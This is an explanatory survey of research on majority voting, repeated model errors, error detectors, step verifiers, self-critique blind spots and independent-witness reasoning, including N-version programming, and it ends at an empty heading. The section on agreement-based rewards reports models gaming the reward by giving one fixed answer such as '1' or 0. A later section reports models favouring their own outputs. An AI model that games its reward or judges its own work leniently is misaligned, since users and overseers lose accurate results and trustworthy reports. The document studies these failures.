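In the first row, the vote discards the only correct answer. The entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.33, the same as in the second row, because the formula uses only the sizes of the groups. Swapping Sydney and Canberra throughout therefore meets the invariance condition. A detector that flags any entropy above 0.5 would accept both wrong results and flag a correct one.

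Taking a majority vote over more samples lowers accuracy when the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital answers "Sydney" 60% of the time and "Canberra" 40% of the time. A single sample is right 40% of the time, but a majority of five is right only 32% of the time and a majority of 25 only 15%. If the two percentages were reversed, accuracy would rise from 60% with one sample to 68% with five and 85% with 25.

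*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often this happens on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. For the small model Qwen2.5-7B, voting over 64 samples raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%, but reduced the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of questions, by as much as 47 percentage points. The average rose because a smaller number of questions gained a lot, one of them by 66 points. On the questions where the samples agreed most, the majority answer was right only 52.5% of the time.

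### Errors that appear in every sample

Tan and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which a model gives the same wrong answer every time. They counted a wrong greedy answer as a repeated error only if all 15 random samples had the same meaning as that answer.

Tan and colleagues counted repeated errors in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, ranging in size from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used general knowledge questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Repeated errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes. The researchers did not establish the cause, but suggested common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later stages of training.

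They then tested four kinds of error detector on each type of mistake. To keep the comparison fair, they used equal numbers of repeated and varying errors and mixed each set with the same number of correct answers. The scores below, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, are for Llama 3.1-8B on SciQ.

| Detector | What it measures | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | How likely the model found the words of its answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
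| Self-critique | The model's probability that its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | The spread of ten samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | The model's internal states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Cross-model probe | The internal states of two models | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy scored best of the three methods that need no training, but it fell below chance on repeated errors. This can easily happen, since a model's answers hardly vary when it repeats an error, while some correct answers vary slightly more and so look more suspect.

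### Reading a second model's internal states

While a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each token. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether an answer is wrong. It learns from examples already marked right or wrong.

The cross-model probe adds a second model, which reads the question and the first model's answer but doesn't write one of its own. A separate probe examines the second model's hidden state. If s₁ and s₂ are the two probes' error scores, the final score is

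(1 − λ)s₁ + λs₂,

where the researchers choose λ by testing values from 0 to 1 on questions with known answers.

The second model helps because different models often make different errors. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. In all 16 comparisons that Tan and colleagues made, adding the second model raised the detection score for repeated errors, by between 0.01 and 0.10. The gains were usually larger when the probes were trained on one set of questions and tested on the other, which is closer to how people would use them. In that harder test, the score for Llama 3.1-8B on SciQ rose from 0.73 to 0.83.

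Larger second models worked better. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the best λ was 0.85 with Llama 3.1-70B as the second model and 1 with Qwen2.5-72B. When λ is 1, the score doesn't use the first model's hidden states.

The method also takes little compute, because the second model reads each answer once instead of generating ten or twenty new ones. But it needs marked examples from questions with known answers, so it relies on an outside reference during training even if nobody consults one afterwards.

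### Newer models

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 mini reached the same level of agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of them.

The data came from 53 graduate students who wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions and again found that GPT-4.1 was more consistent than mini but no more accurate. Similarly, in a small test of three Claude models, Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, but Sonnet 4.6 was right slightly more often.

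Part of this agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content on only 56% of the questions. Shuffling exposes errors caused by a preference for a particular letter, which repeated sampling in a fixed order would miss. If the model has the science wrong, it will still choose the same wrong option wherever it appears, so shuffling can't reveal the error.

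Reasoning chains might be expected to break up repeated errors by giving a model more ways to reach an answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found the opposite. The study compared two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning switched on and off, which changes how the model answers without changing its parameters. It took eight samples per question and calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match:

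C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1),

where n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give answer a. If four of five wrong answers are "12" and the other is "15", C is (4 × 3) / (5 × 4) = 0.6. If all five differ, it is zero.

Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons, across five question sets and both model sizes. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Reasoning also made the models right more often, which left fewer questions on which a repeated error could win the vote. The share of questions with fewer than half the samples correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. In Althoubi's results the two effects roughly cancelled, and voting achieved about a quarter of the available improvement on MATH-500 with or without reasoning.

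When Althoubi counted all errors together, the entropy of the sampled answers still scored between 0.83 and 0.88 across eight models. This is compatible with Tan and colleagues' 0.46, which covers only the errors that every sample shares. Semantic entropy remains useful as a general warning, but a low value does little to show whether a particular confident answer is a repeated error.

A model that consistently applies a wrong concept will also spread the error across different questions. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models apply a concept across related medical prompts. More consistent models were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in benchmark scores.

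### When agreement becomes the reward

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to make rewarded responses more likely. For mathematics, the reward usually depends on whether the final answer matches a known one. Known answers are scarce for hard problems, so researchers have tried using the majority vote instead.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 responses from a model to each problem and gave a reward of 1 to those that matched the most common answer and 0 to the rest. They then updated the model and repeated the process. On two of three training sets, the model's best accuracy was roughly double its starting accuracy and about the same as with training on the true answers. On the third set, accuracy peaked after 400–600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write near-random text followed by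 the same final answer to almost every problem.

When a model is rewarded for agreement among its own answers, it can earn the maximum reward by giving the same answer every time. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a small Qwen3 model ended up answering "1" to nearly everything. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of problems whose answer is 1. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but then gave 0 as its final answer. It received the full reward because all the other samples also ended in 0.

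He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain how a small lead grows. Let p be the probability of the majority answer. If training ran to its optimum for a fixed reward, the new probability would be

p′ = kp / (kp + 1 − p),

where k is greater than 1 and depends on how tightly the training keeps the model close to its previous behaviour. The odds of the majority answer are multiplied by k each time. With k = 2, a probability of 60% becomes 75%, then 86%, then 92%. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the majority answer is correct.

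*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes between errors from drawing too few samples and errors in the answer the model is most likely to give. The first kind behaves like random error in measurement and the second like systematic error, so drawing more samples reduces only the first.

### Why it sometimes works

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for why accuracy improves even if the vote can only strengthen what the model already prefers. Each training step combines the adjustments from many problems and applies the total to one shared set of parameters. If the adjustments from wrong votes point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, while those from correct votes add up. A wrong vote on one problem then has little effect even on the model's answer to that problem.

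To test this, Wilson and colleagues took correct rewards and reversed about 20% of them. They compared the resulting adjustment to the model with the one from the unaltered rewards, using a measure that is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Reversing rewards at random gave an estimate of 1.01 (sampling error can push it slightly above 1). Reversing the rewards for the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones gave 0.29. When they reversed about 30% by length, the estimate was −0.13, so training would have moved the model slightly in the wrong direction. In all five models tested, the majority vote's own mistakes had an effect similar to that of random reversals.

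A model's own majority vote is still a worse training signal than the true answers over a whole training run. Wilson and colleagues found that 20 steps of training raised majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 77.2% when the model trained on its own votes, and to 84.5% when it trained on true answers. Their runs were short, and the mistakes had begun to accumulate slightly faster than unrelated mistakes would.

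*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) suggests how cancellation gives way to collapse. A change that affects all answers in the same way, such as a general preference for "1", gains a little reward from every problem, while a change that helps with one problem gains reward only from that problem. The shared preference therefore grows faster with a larger training set. In the paper's experiments, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back. Like the surveyor's offset, the shared preference moves every answer together, so the answers still agree.

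He and colleagues also found that the size of the training set matters. Training on small sets avoided collapse, even when the model's initial answers were all wrong, but on a large set their most stable settings still failed after about 1,000 steps. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to find when performance peaks. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), ignoring problems whose majority answer was wrong stabilised training, but identifying those problems also required the true answers.

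### Contrast-consistent search

An earlier project tried to use consistency to find out what a model "knows" without relying on what it writes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without any marked answers. It takes a yes-or-no question and makes two versions, one that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No". The probe reads the model's hidden state for each and produces two probabilities, p₊ and p₋, that the version is true. Training minimises

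(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term checks consistency, since exactly one version should be true. The second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything, which would satisfy the first. The hope was that truth would be one of very few features in the hidden states to behave this way.

In 2023, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the test equally well. Consider one probe that tracks the truth and another that tracks whether the question is about an animal:

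| Question | Correct answer | Truth probe (p₊, p₋) | Animal probe (p₊, p₋) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do cats have fur? | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Can penguins fly? | No | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is Oslo in Norway? | Yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is Oslo in Spain? | No | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Every pair adds up to 1 and contains a zero, so both probes score perfectly. A probe can get the same score from any yes-or-no property of a question by outputting p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h, where h is 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that gets every answer backwards also scores perfectly.

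Despite the proof, the search may still find truth instead of animals. A simple probe can pick up only features that the hidden states represent clearly, and truth may be one of them, but it has to stand out from the others. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method first removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, which is the wording, and that the next most prominent feature need not be knowledge. It proposes grouping similar hidden states and normalising each group separately, so that distracting features stand out less. The probes that Tan and colleagues used in 2025 avoid the ambiguity by learning from answers marked as right or wrong. A probe that detected animals instead of truth would misclassify the answers about penguins.

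## Reasoning chains with an early slip, and why self-critique misses it

Suppose a straight fence is 60 metres long, with a post every 5 metres and one at each end. Posts cost £40 each. A language model works out the total like this:

1. 60 ÷ 5 = 12, so the fence needs 12 posts.
2. 12 × £40 = £480, so the posts cost £480.

The model then checks its answer by working backwards. £480 ÷ £40 = 12 posts, and 12 × 5 = 60 metres, which is the right length. But the fence needs 13 posts, which cost £520. Dividing 60 by 5 counts the gaps, and a straight fence has one more post than it has gaps.

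The check passes because it runs the same mistaken rule in reverse. If L is the length, the chain calculates the cost as 40 × L/5, and the check calculates the length as 5 × cost/40. The second formula undoes the first, so it returns L for a fence of any length. Here is what the same check does to three different chains:

| Chain | Posts | Cost | Length according to the check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
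| Counts gaps instead of posts | 12 | £480 | 60 m | Passes |
| Counts gaps, then multiplies wrongly | 12 | £470 | 58.75 m | Fails |
| Correct | 13 | £520 | 65 m | Fails |

The check catches the slip in multiplication but also rejects the right answer, so a model that trusted it would change £520 to £480.

Comparing two fences doesn't help either. Extending the fence to 65 metres adds one post under both the right rule and the wrong one, because the missing post cancels in the subtraction. A very short fence does expose the mistake, since a 5-metre fence with a post at each end clearly has two posts and the chain's rule gives one.

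### Steps that follow and steps that are true

A step follows from earlier steps if it must be true whenever they are all true. A step that follows can still be false if an earlier step is false.

| Step | Follows from what came before? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| 60 ÷ 5 = 12, so the fence has 12 gaps | Yes | Yes |
| So it needs 12 posts | No | No |
| So the posts cost £480 | Yes | No |

In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) call the second row a native error and the third an accumulation error. An accumulation error is a valid step that depends on a false one.

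Researchers disagree about how to grade the third row. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts every step that derives from a mistake as wrong. *ProcessBench* (2024), a widely used test for verifiers, avoids the question because verifiers only have to find the earliest error. One of the prompts in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tells the grader to check both that each step is correct and that it follows from the steps before it.

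The difference matters most when a chain states its mistaken assumption openly. Suppose the first line is "A fence needs one post for every 5 metres". Then "60 ÷ 5 = 12 posts" follows from it, and so does £480. A verifier that tests only whether each step follows from earlier ones will find nothing wrong after the first line, and it can't test the first line this way because nothing comes before it. Somebody has to compare that line with the original problem or a real fence. *Graph of Verification* (2025) describes a system that checks each part of a chain against the parts it has already accepted, and stops at the first error. If the system accepts the opening line, nothing in the later steps should make it stop.

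Mukherjee and colleagues' method tests the two properties separately. A model first picks out the few earlier steps that each step depends on. It then checks each step's arithmetic in isolation and its logic against those earlier steps alone. A program then marks any step that passed but depends on a failed one as an accumulation error. The method identified errors 6 to 16 percentage points more accurately than giving the model the whole chain. In the fence chain, the arithmetic check would pass 60 ÷ 5 = 12, and the logic check could catch the slip only if the model recognises that posts and gaps are different things.

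### Locating the first wrong step

ProcessBench gives a verifier a mathematical problem and a step-by-step solution. The verifier must name the first wrong step or say that there is none. Let a be the share of flawed solutions in which it names the right step, and b the share of correct solutions that it accepts. Its score is

2ab / (a + b),

which researchers usually multiply by 100. A verifier that accepts everything has b = 1 and a = 0, so it scores zero.

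Pandit and colleagues built a harder test from recent mathematics competitions. Expert annotators spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by leading models. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to grade steps, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the new test, and Llama 3.3-70B scored 58.0 and 2.5. GPT-5 scored highest on the new test, at 69.7. These scores date from October 2025, and stronger models have come out since.

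The weaker verifiers failed because they accepted nearly every step. In one solution, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases but left out the case where a certain number was even. A verifier approved the step, although the annotators had marked it incomplete. The missing case, like the thirteenth post, never appeared in the chain.

Verifiers did better with more reasoning. When marking every step, gpt-oss-120B scored 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting and 74.6 at its highest. Voting among up to 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference.

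Pandit and colleagues also found that models were usually more accurate at judging their own steps than at producing them, which they take as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. But a verifier can match the solver's accuracy without finding any mistakes. If 70% of a solution's steps are right, a verifier that accepts all of them judges 70% correctly.

In *Temporal Consistency for LLM Reasoning Process Error Identification*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) got better results by making verifiers review their own verdicts. Five copies of a model each identify the first wrong step, then recheck their own verdicts without seeing the other copies' verdicts. The process ends when the majority choice has stayed the same for three rounds without losing support, or after ten rounds. In one example, a solution assumed that a packet of spoons held five, although the problem didn't give the number.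 Two of three verifiers at first picked the paragraph before the mistake, but after one recheck all three picked the correct paragraph.

| Model | One verdict | Vote of five | Debate | Temporal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 29.3 | 48.9 | 57.6 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 65.9 | 66.8 | 69.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.9 | 54.2 | 54.6 | 58.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.3 | 17.6 | 17.7 | 22.5 |

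These are ProcessBench scores. Some of the gain may come from extra computation, since the method needs at least 15 verdicts per solution and the debate used ten. The method works only because correct verdicts tend to change less often than wrong ones when rechecked. But a verifier that treats the number of posts as equal to the number of gaps can accept the wrong count of 12 posts in every round.

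A verifier can also be trained on marked steps. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a model trained on step labels at large scale got the best ProcessBench result, while a model trained on automatically guessed labels did very badly.

### Looking at the computation instead of the text

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues at Meta's FAIR laboratory and the University of Edinburgh looked for errors in the internal calculations of Llama 3.1-8B. They replaced parts of the model with substitutes whose signals are easier to interpret. For each reasoning step, they graphed which signals influenced which and summarized the graph in measurements such as the number of active signals. They then trained a classifier on the measurements from steps already marked right or wrong.

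The scores below use the same scale as those for Tan and colleagues' detectors, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Best simpler method | Circuit-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| True-or-false logic | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| School word problems | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The classifier learned patterns specific to each task. When trained on arithmetic and tested on word problems, it scored 0.57, worse than the simpler method.

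They also used the graphs to repair a mistake. Asked for 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model wrote 5 + 9 = 14, then 7 × 14 = 98, then 98 + 7 = 105. Each calculation is correct, as in the fence chain, but the model multiplied too early. The graph showed unusually strong activity in a signal associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that signal to zero, the model continued with 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. They repaired another error by strengthening a weak signal. Two repairs don't establish a general method, and Zhao and colleagues say theirs needs too much computation to be a practical verifier. But the repairs do show that a wrong step can leave traces in the model's computation even when the written arithmetic is correct.

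### Three explanations for failed self-critique

A model might miss the slip in its own fence chain for any of these reasons:

- **Knowledge gap.** It doesn't know that a straight fence has one more post than gaps, or can't apply the fact here.
- **Anchoring.** The words "12 posts" are already in the conversation, and they pull later text towards the same conclusion.
- **Reluctance.** It could find the slip in someone else's work but tends not to correct its own.

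Moving the error to a different place helps to separate them:

| Explanation | Would the model catch the same text in a user's message? | Would it catch the answer in a new session, without the reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | No | No |
| Anchoring | No, since the text is still there | More often |
| Reluctance | More often | More often |

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, ran the first of these tests on 14 open models without built-in reasoning. In one condition, Tsui inserted a wrong answer or flawed solution into the model's own turn, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. In the other, the same text appeared in the user's message. The table gives the average share of cases in which the models then reached the right answer.

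| Error | In the model's turn | In the user's message | In the model's turn, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to trivial questions | 50% | 91% | 96% |
| Planted errors in school word problems | 18% | 88% | 80% |
| Errors from real model-written solutions | 20% | 62% | 50% |

Tsui defines the blind spot as one minus the ratio of the first percentage to the second. For the school problems, this is 1 − 18/88, or about 79%. The average for all three sets was 64.5%.

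A knowledge gap can't explain this difference, because the models corrected the same errors in a user's message. Anchoring on the text alone can't explain it either, since the text was the same in both places. But the result doesn't quite establish reluctance, because the model was continuing its own turn in one condition and starting a new one in the other. Tsui could not vary the speaker and the position separately, and so attributes the effect to "conversational role" rather than authorship.

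Training seems to cause much of the blind spot. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in several collections of example answers used to train ordinary models, and the typical example contained none. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models, which learn from many such examples, had little or no blind spot. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89% without any training. However, every item in the test contained an error, so the results don't show how often adding "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

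The results differ for mistakes that the models made themselves. Tsui took errors that small models had left uncorrected and put them in a user's message. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3–10.8% of cases. A knowledge gap most likely explains the other 90% or so. The test can't prove this, because many of the problems were very hard and a model could notice an error but still fail to solve the problem.

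Pandit and colleagues' results are also a reason for caution about blaming a model's reluctance to criticize itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors when the solutions were its own, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions. Gemini's mistakes may have been harder to see.

### New sessions and other reviewers

*Cross-Context Review* (2026) found that reviewing in a new session worked better than reviewing twice in the original conversation, where the second review brought no clear improvement over a single one. This fits the anchoring explanation, but a new session also removes any sign that the model wrote the work, so reluctance to criticize its own work would produce the same result. The language of the reviews also differed between these two conditions.

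*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to other models. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, point out that the same work found the bias depended on where the text appeared in the conversation, and that telling a model it had written the text was not enough to cause it. This agrees with Tsui's emphasis on role and makes "reluctance" a somewhat misleading name for the behaviour.

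Self-critics can also be too harsh. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model answered questions, a reviewer accepted or rejected each answer, and the first model revised the rejected ones. When the model reviewed its own answers, it detected more errors than any other reviewer but also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy didn't improve significantly. A reviewer from a different model family detected fewer errors but produced the only significant gain in accuracy.

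| | Self-review | Reviewer from another family |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections that led to a repair | 15% | 43% |
| Rejections that changed nothing | 41% | 14% |
| Rejections for each useful repair | 6.6 | 2.3 |

Self-review did little damage only because the model usually kept the correct answers it had wrongly rejected. Of 18 such answers, it kept 15 and changed three for the worse. If it had changed all 18, its accuracy would have been lower than with no review.

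Reasoning models seldom change an answer once they have reached one. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined the checking that these models do after their first candidate answer. Most of it confirmed that answer, and usually less than 2% of it turned a wrong answer into a right one. Some of this is expected, because a correct first answer needs no correction. But the result suggests that the small blind spot Tsui measured on inserted errors is a poor guide to how often these models fix their own errors.

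All three explanations probably play a part. Conversational role matters for errors that a model can recognise, while most of the natural errors in Tsui's test look more like gaps in knowledge or ability. Anchoring has the weakest support as a separate cause, because the new-session experiment changes too many things at once. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that earlier work had not formally explained why writing a token makes a model less likely to detect an error in it.

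### Verifiers that become more lenient

In self-critique, a model often audits an answer, repairs it and then audits again. Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested whether one audit and repair affects the next audit. They gave three open models solutions from ProcessBench that human annotators had marked as correct, so any error a model reported was a false alarm. Some conversations contained the model's earlier audit and repair of a different problem, while others contained an unrelated exchange of similar length.

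The earlier audit and repair reduced false alarms by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points in all three models, under all five wordings of the instructions. This could mean the models had become better at recognising correct work, or just less likely to object. To find out which, the researchers also tested the models on 929 flawed solutions.

Let H be the share of flawed solutions that a verifier rejects and F the share of correct ones that it rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

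d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A higher d′ means that the verifier separates good work from bad more reliably. A higher c means that it is more lenient. The reported rates for one model, Ministral-3-14B, give these figures:

| | Flawed solutions rejected | Correct solutions rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier conversation | 96.9% | 69.1% | 1.37 | −1.18 |
| After an audit and repair | 95.7% | 62.6% | 1.40 | −1.02 |

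Nearly all of the change is in c. The models became more lenient in all 15 combinations, with no detectable gain in d′, although the experiment was only half as sensitive to changes in d′ as to changes in c.

Leniency helped here because the models had been rejecting so many correct solutions. When the researchers read 50 of Ministral's false alarms, 41 were simply wrong. The average of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones rose in all 15 combinations. With reasoning switched on, the two Qwen models started with false-alarm rates of only about 6%. They still became more lenient, but that average no longer rose. More leniency would probably harm a verifier that already accepts nearly everything, like the weaker ones on Hard2Verify.

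The effect isn't universal. One Gemma model became slightly stricter after an audit and repair. Mazaheri and Mazaheri had excluded it and another Gemma model because the models' false-alarm rates hardly changed when they were told to be strict or lenient. The study covers only mathematics and open models.

### Does anyone test off-by-one slips separately?

No published test seems to show whether models miss off-by-one slips more often than random arithmetic slips. Tsui's set of trivial questions comes closest, with 144 off-by-one errors, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and 142 "flip" errors, such as naming the larger number when the question asks for the smaller. But Tsui reports one score for the whole set, and neither group consists of random slips.

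Other researchers classify errors without measuring how well self-critique catches each kind. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) separates arithmetic errors from logical ones but has no category for off-by-one slips. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) mentions off-by-one slips under miscounted lengths, and *Reasoning Jury* (2026) has categories for wrong counting formulas and invalid boundary conditions. *Evaluating and Improving Large Language Models for Competitive Program Generation* (2025) gives off-by-one errors in code their own class among boundary errors, which often go undetected until a test uses an extreme input.

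*TimeStampEval* (2025), which tests how well models find passages in a transcript, reports off-by-one errors in 1.7% of answers from Google's models and 3.2% from OpenAI's in the best prompt format. In *Tokenization counts* (2024), 24 of 25 remaining errors in one set of additions were off by one, as were 53 of 56 in another. But subtracting one of the numbers from the total easily exposes an addition error like this. The fence slip passes its check because the calculation and the check use the same wrong rule, and it would still pass if the rule were off by ten.

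A direct test would need three versions of the fence chain: the correct one, one with 12 posts at £480, and one with 13 posts at £530. A model could reject £530 without working out how many posts the fence needs, because dividing the total by the price per post gives 13.25. To reject £480, it has to go back to the question and count the posts. Each version would appear in the model's own turn, in a user's message and in a new session. Because the fence puzzle is well known, the test should also use less familiar cases, such as counting the pages from 20 to 35.

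## When agreement between checkers is evidence

A model that reviews its own fence sum may repeat its mistake, so its agreement adds little evidence that the answer is right. Agreement from a second model is closer to independent evidence. People add a second checker because they think it unlikely that both will make the same mistake.

The philosopher C. I. Lewis made this argument in 1946, with an example of "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". Erik Olsson quotes the passage in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. A mistaken witness could tell any of many false stories, so two who are mistaken independently will rarely tell the same one. When they agree, the story is probably true, even if neither witness would be convincing alone.

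Suppose a question has ten possible answers and two witnesses are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors spread evenly over the nine wrong answers. Both are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and they agree on a wrong answer with probability 0.4 × 0.4 / 9, or about 0.018. An agreed answer is therefore right with probability 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.018), or about 95%.

If the two always make the same errors, they always agree, and an agreed answer is right only 60% of the time. Most real cases lie somewhere between. Here is what happens if the second witness copies the first on some questions and answers independently on the rest:

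| Questions on which the second copies the first | How often they agree | How often an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 95% |
| 10% | 44% | 87% |
| 25% | 53% | 79% |
| 50% | 69% | 70% |
| All | 100% | 60% |

To reach 95%, the witnesses must be independent and their wrong answers must be spread out. If everyone who gets the question wrong gives the same popular answer, such as Sydney for the capital of Australia, two independent witnesses agree on it 16% of the time, and an agreed answer is right only 69% of the time. The same is true of any yes-or-no question, including a verifier's decision to accept or reject a claim, because there is only one wrong answer.

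### Can worthless witnesses support each other?

Lewis also required each witness to have some credibility of their own. To see why, let L be the probability that a witness gives a certain report if it is true, divided by the probability that they give it if it is false. With independent witnesses,

odds after both reports = odds before × L₁ × L₂.

A witness who is right 60% of the time has L = 0.6 / (0.4/9) = 13.5. With ten equally likely answers, the odds start at 1 to 9. One report raises them to 1.5 to 1, or 60%, and a second raises them to about 20 to 1, or 95%. Witnesses who are right only 20% of the time have L = 2.25. If two of them agree, their answer is 36% likely to be right, and if four agree, it is 74% likely. Someone who guesses at random has L = 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 9 however many guessers agree.

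The philosopher Laurence BonJour disagreed with Lewis in 1985, arguing that enough agreement among independent witnesses could establish a claim even if none of them had any initial credibility. Michael Huemer argued against this in 1997, and Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. Their argument is the multiplication above with every L equal to 1. Huemer later withdrew his objection, preferring other definitions of independence and of lacking credibility. Under those definitions, agreement can raise the probability of a claim, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Huemer did not show that it must.

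Bovens and Hartmann studied reports that support one another without being identical. In 2003 they proved that even when two sets of reports were equally probable beforehand, the reliability of the witnesses can determine which set is more likely to be true. So no ranking of sets of reports by coherence alone can be right in every case.

In these proofs, independence means that once you know whether the claim is true, knowing one witness's report doesn't help you predict the other's. Keeping the witnesses apart doesn't guarantee this, because two people who have never met can learn the same mistake from the same textbook.

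### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers have used the witness argument to make software more reliable. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write programs from the same specification, and a voter takes the majority output. If three programs each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together in about three runs per million.

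*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption directly. Students at two universities, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They agreed not to discuss the project with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment began. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

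Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 tests, when independent failures at the observed rates would have produced only about 130 such tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and a California program failed on every one of those tests. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

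Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half involved more than one program. In one part of the task, for example, a program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. These mistakes happened because some parts of the problem were harder than others, not because of the specification. The students gave very similar answers about what they had found difficult.

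The experiment covered one task and fairly short programs. It counted failures on the same test even when the wrong outputs differed, although a voter can detect that disagreement. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some had misdescribed it. They had claimed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence would suggest, not that it doesn't work.

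Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't show whether programs fail independently when the software is of the most critical kind. If two programs each fail once in a million runs and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in a trillion runs, and nobody can run that many tests.

The idea has become popular again because language models make extra versions easy to produce, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). But if one model writes all the versions, their authors have even more in common than the 27 students did.

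### The false-agreement formula

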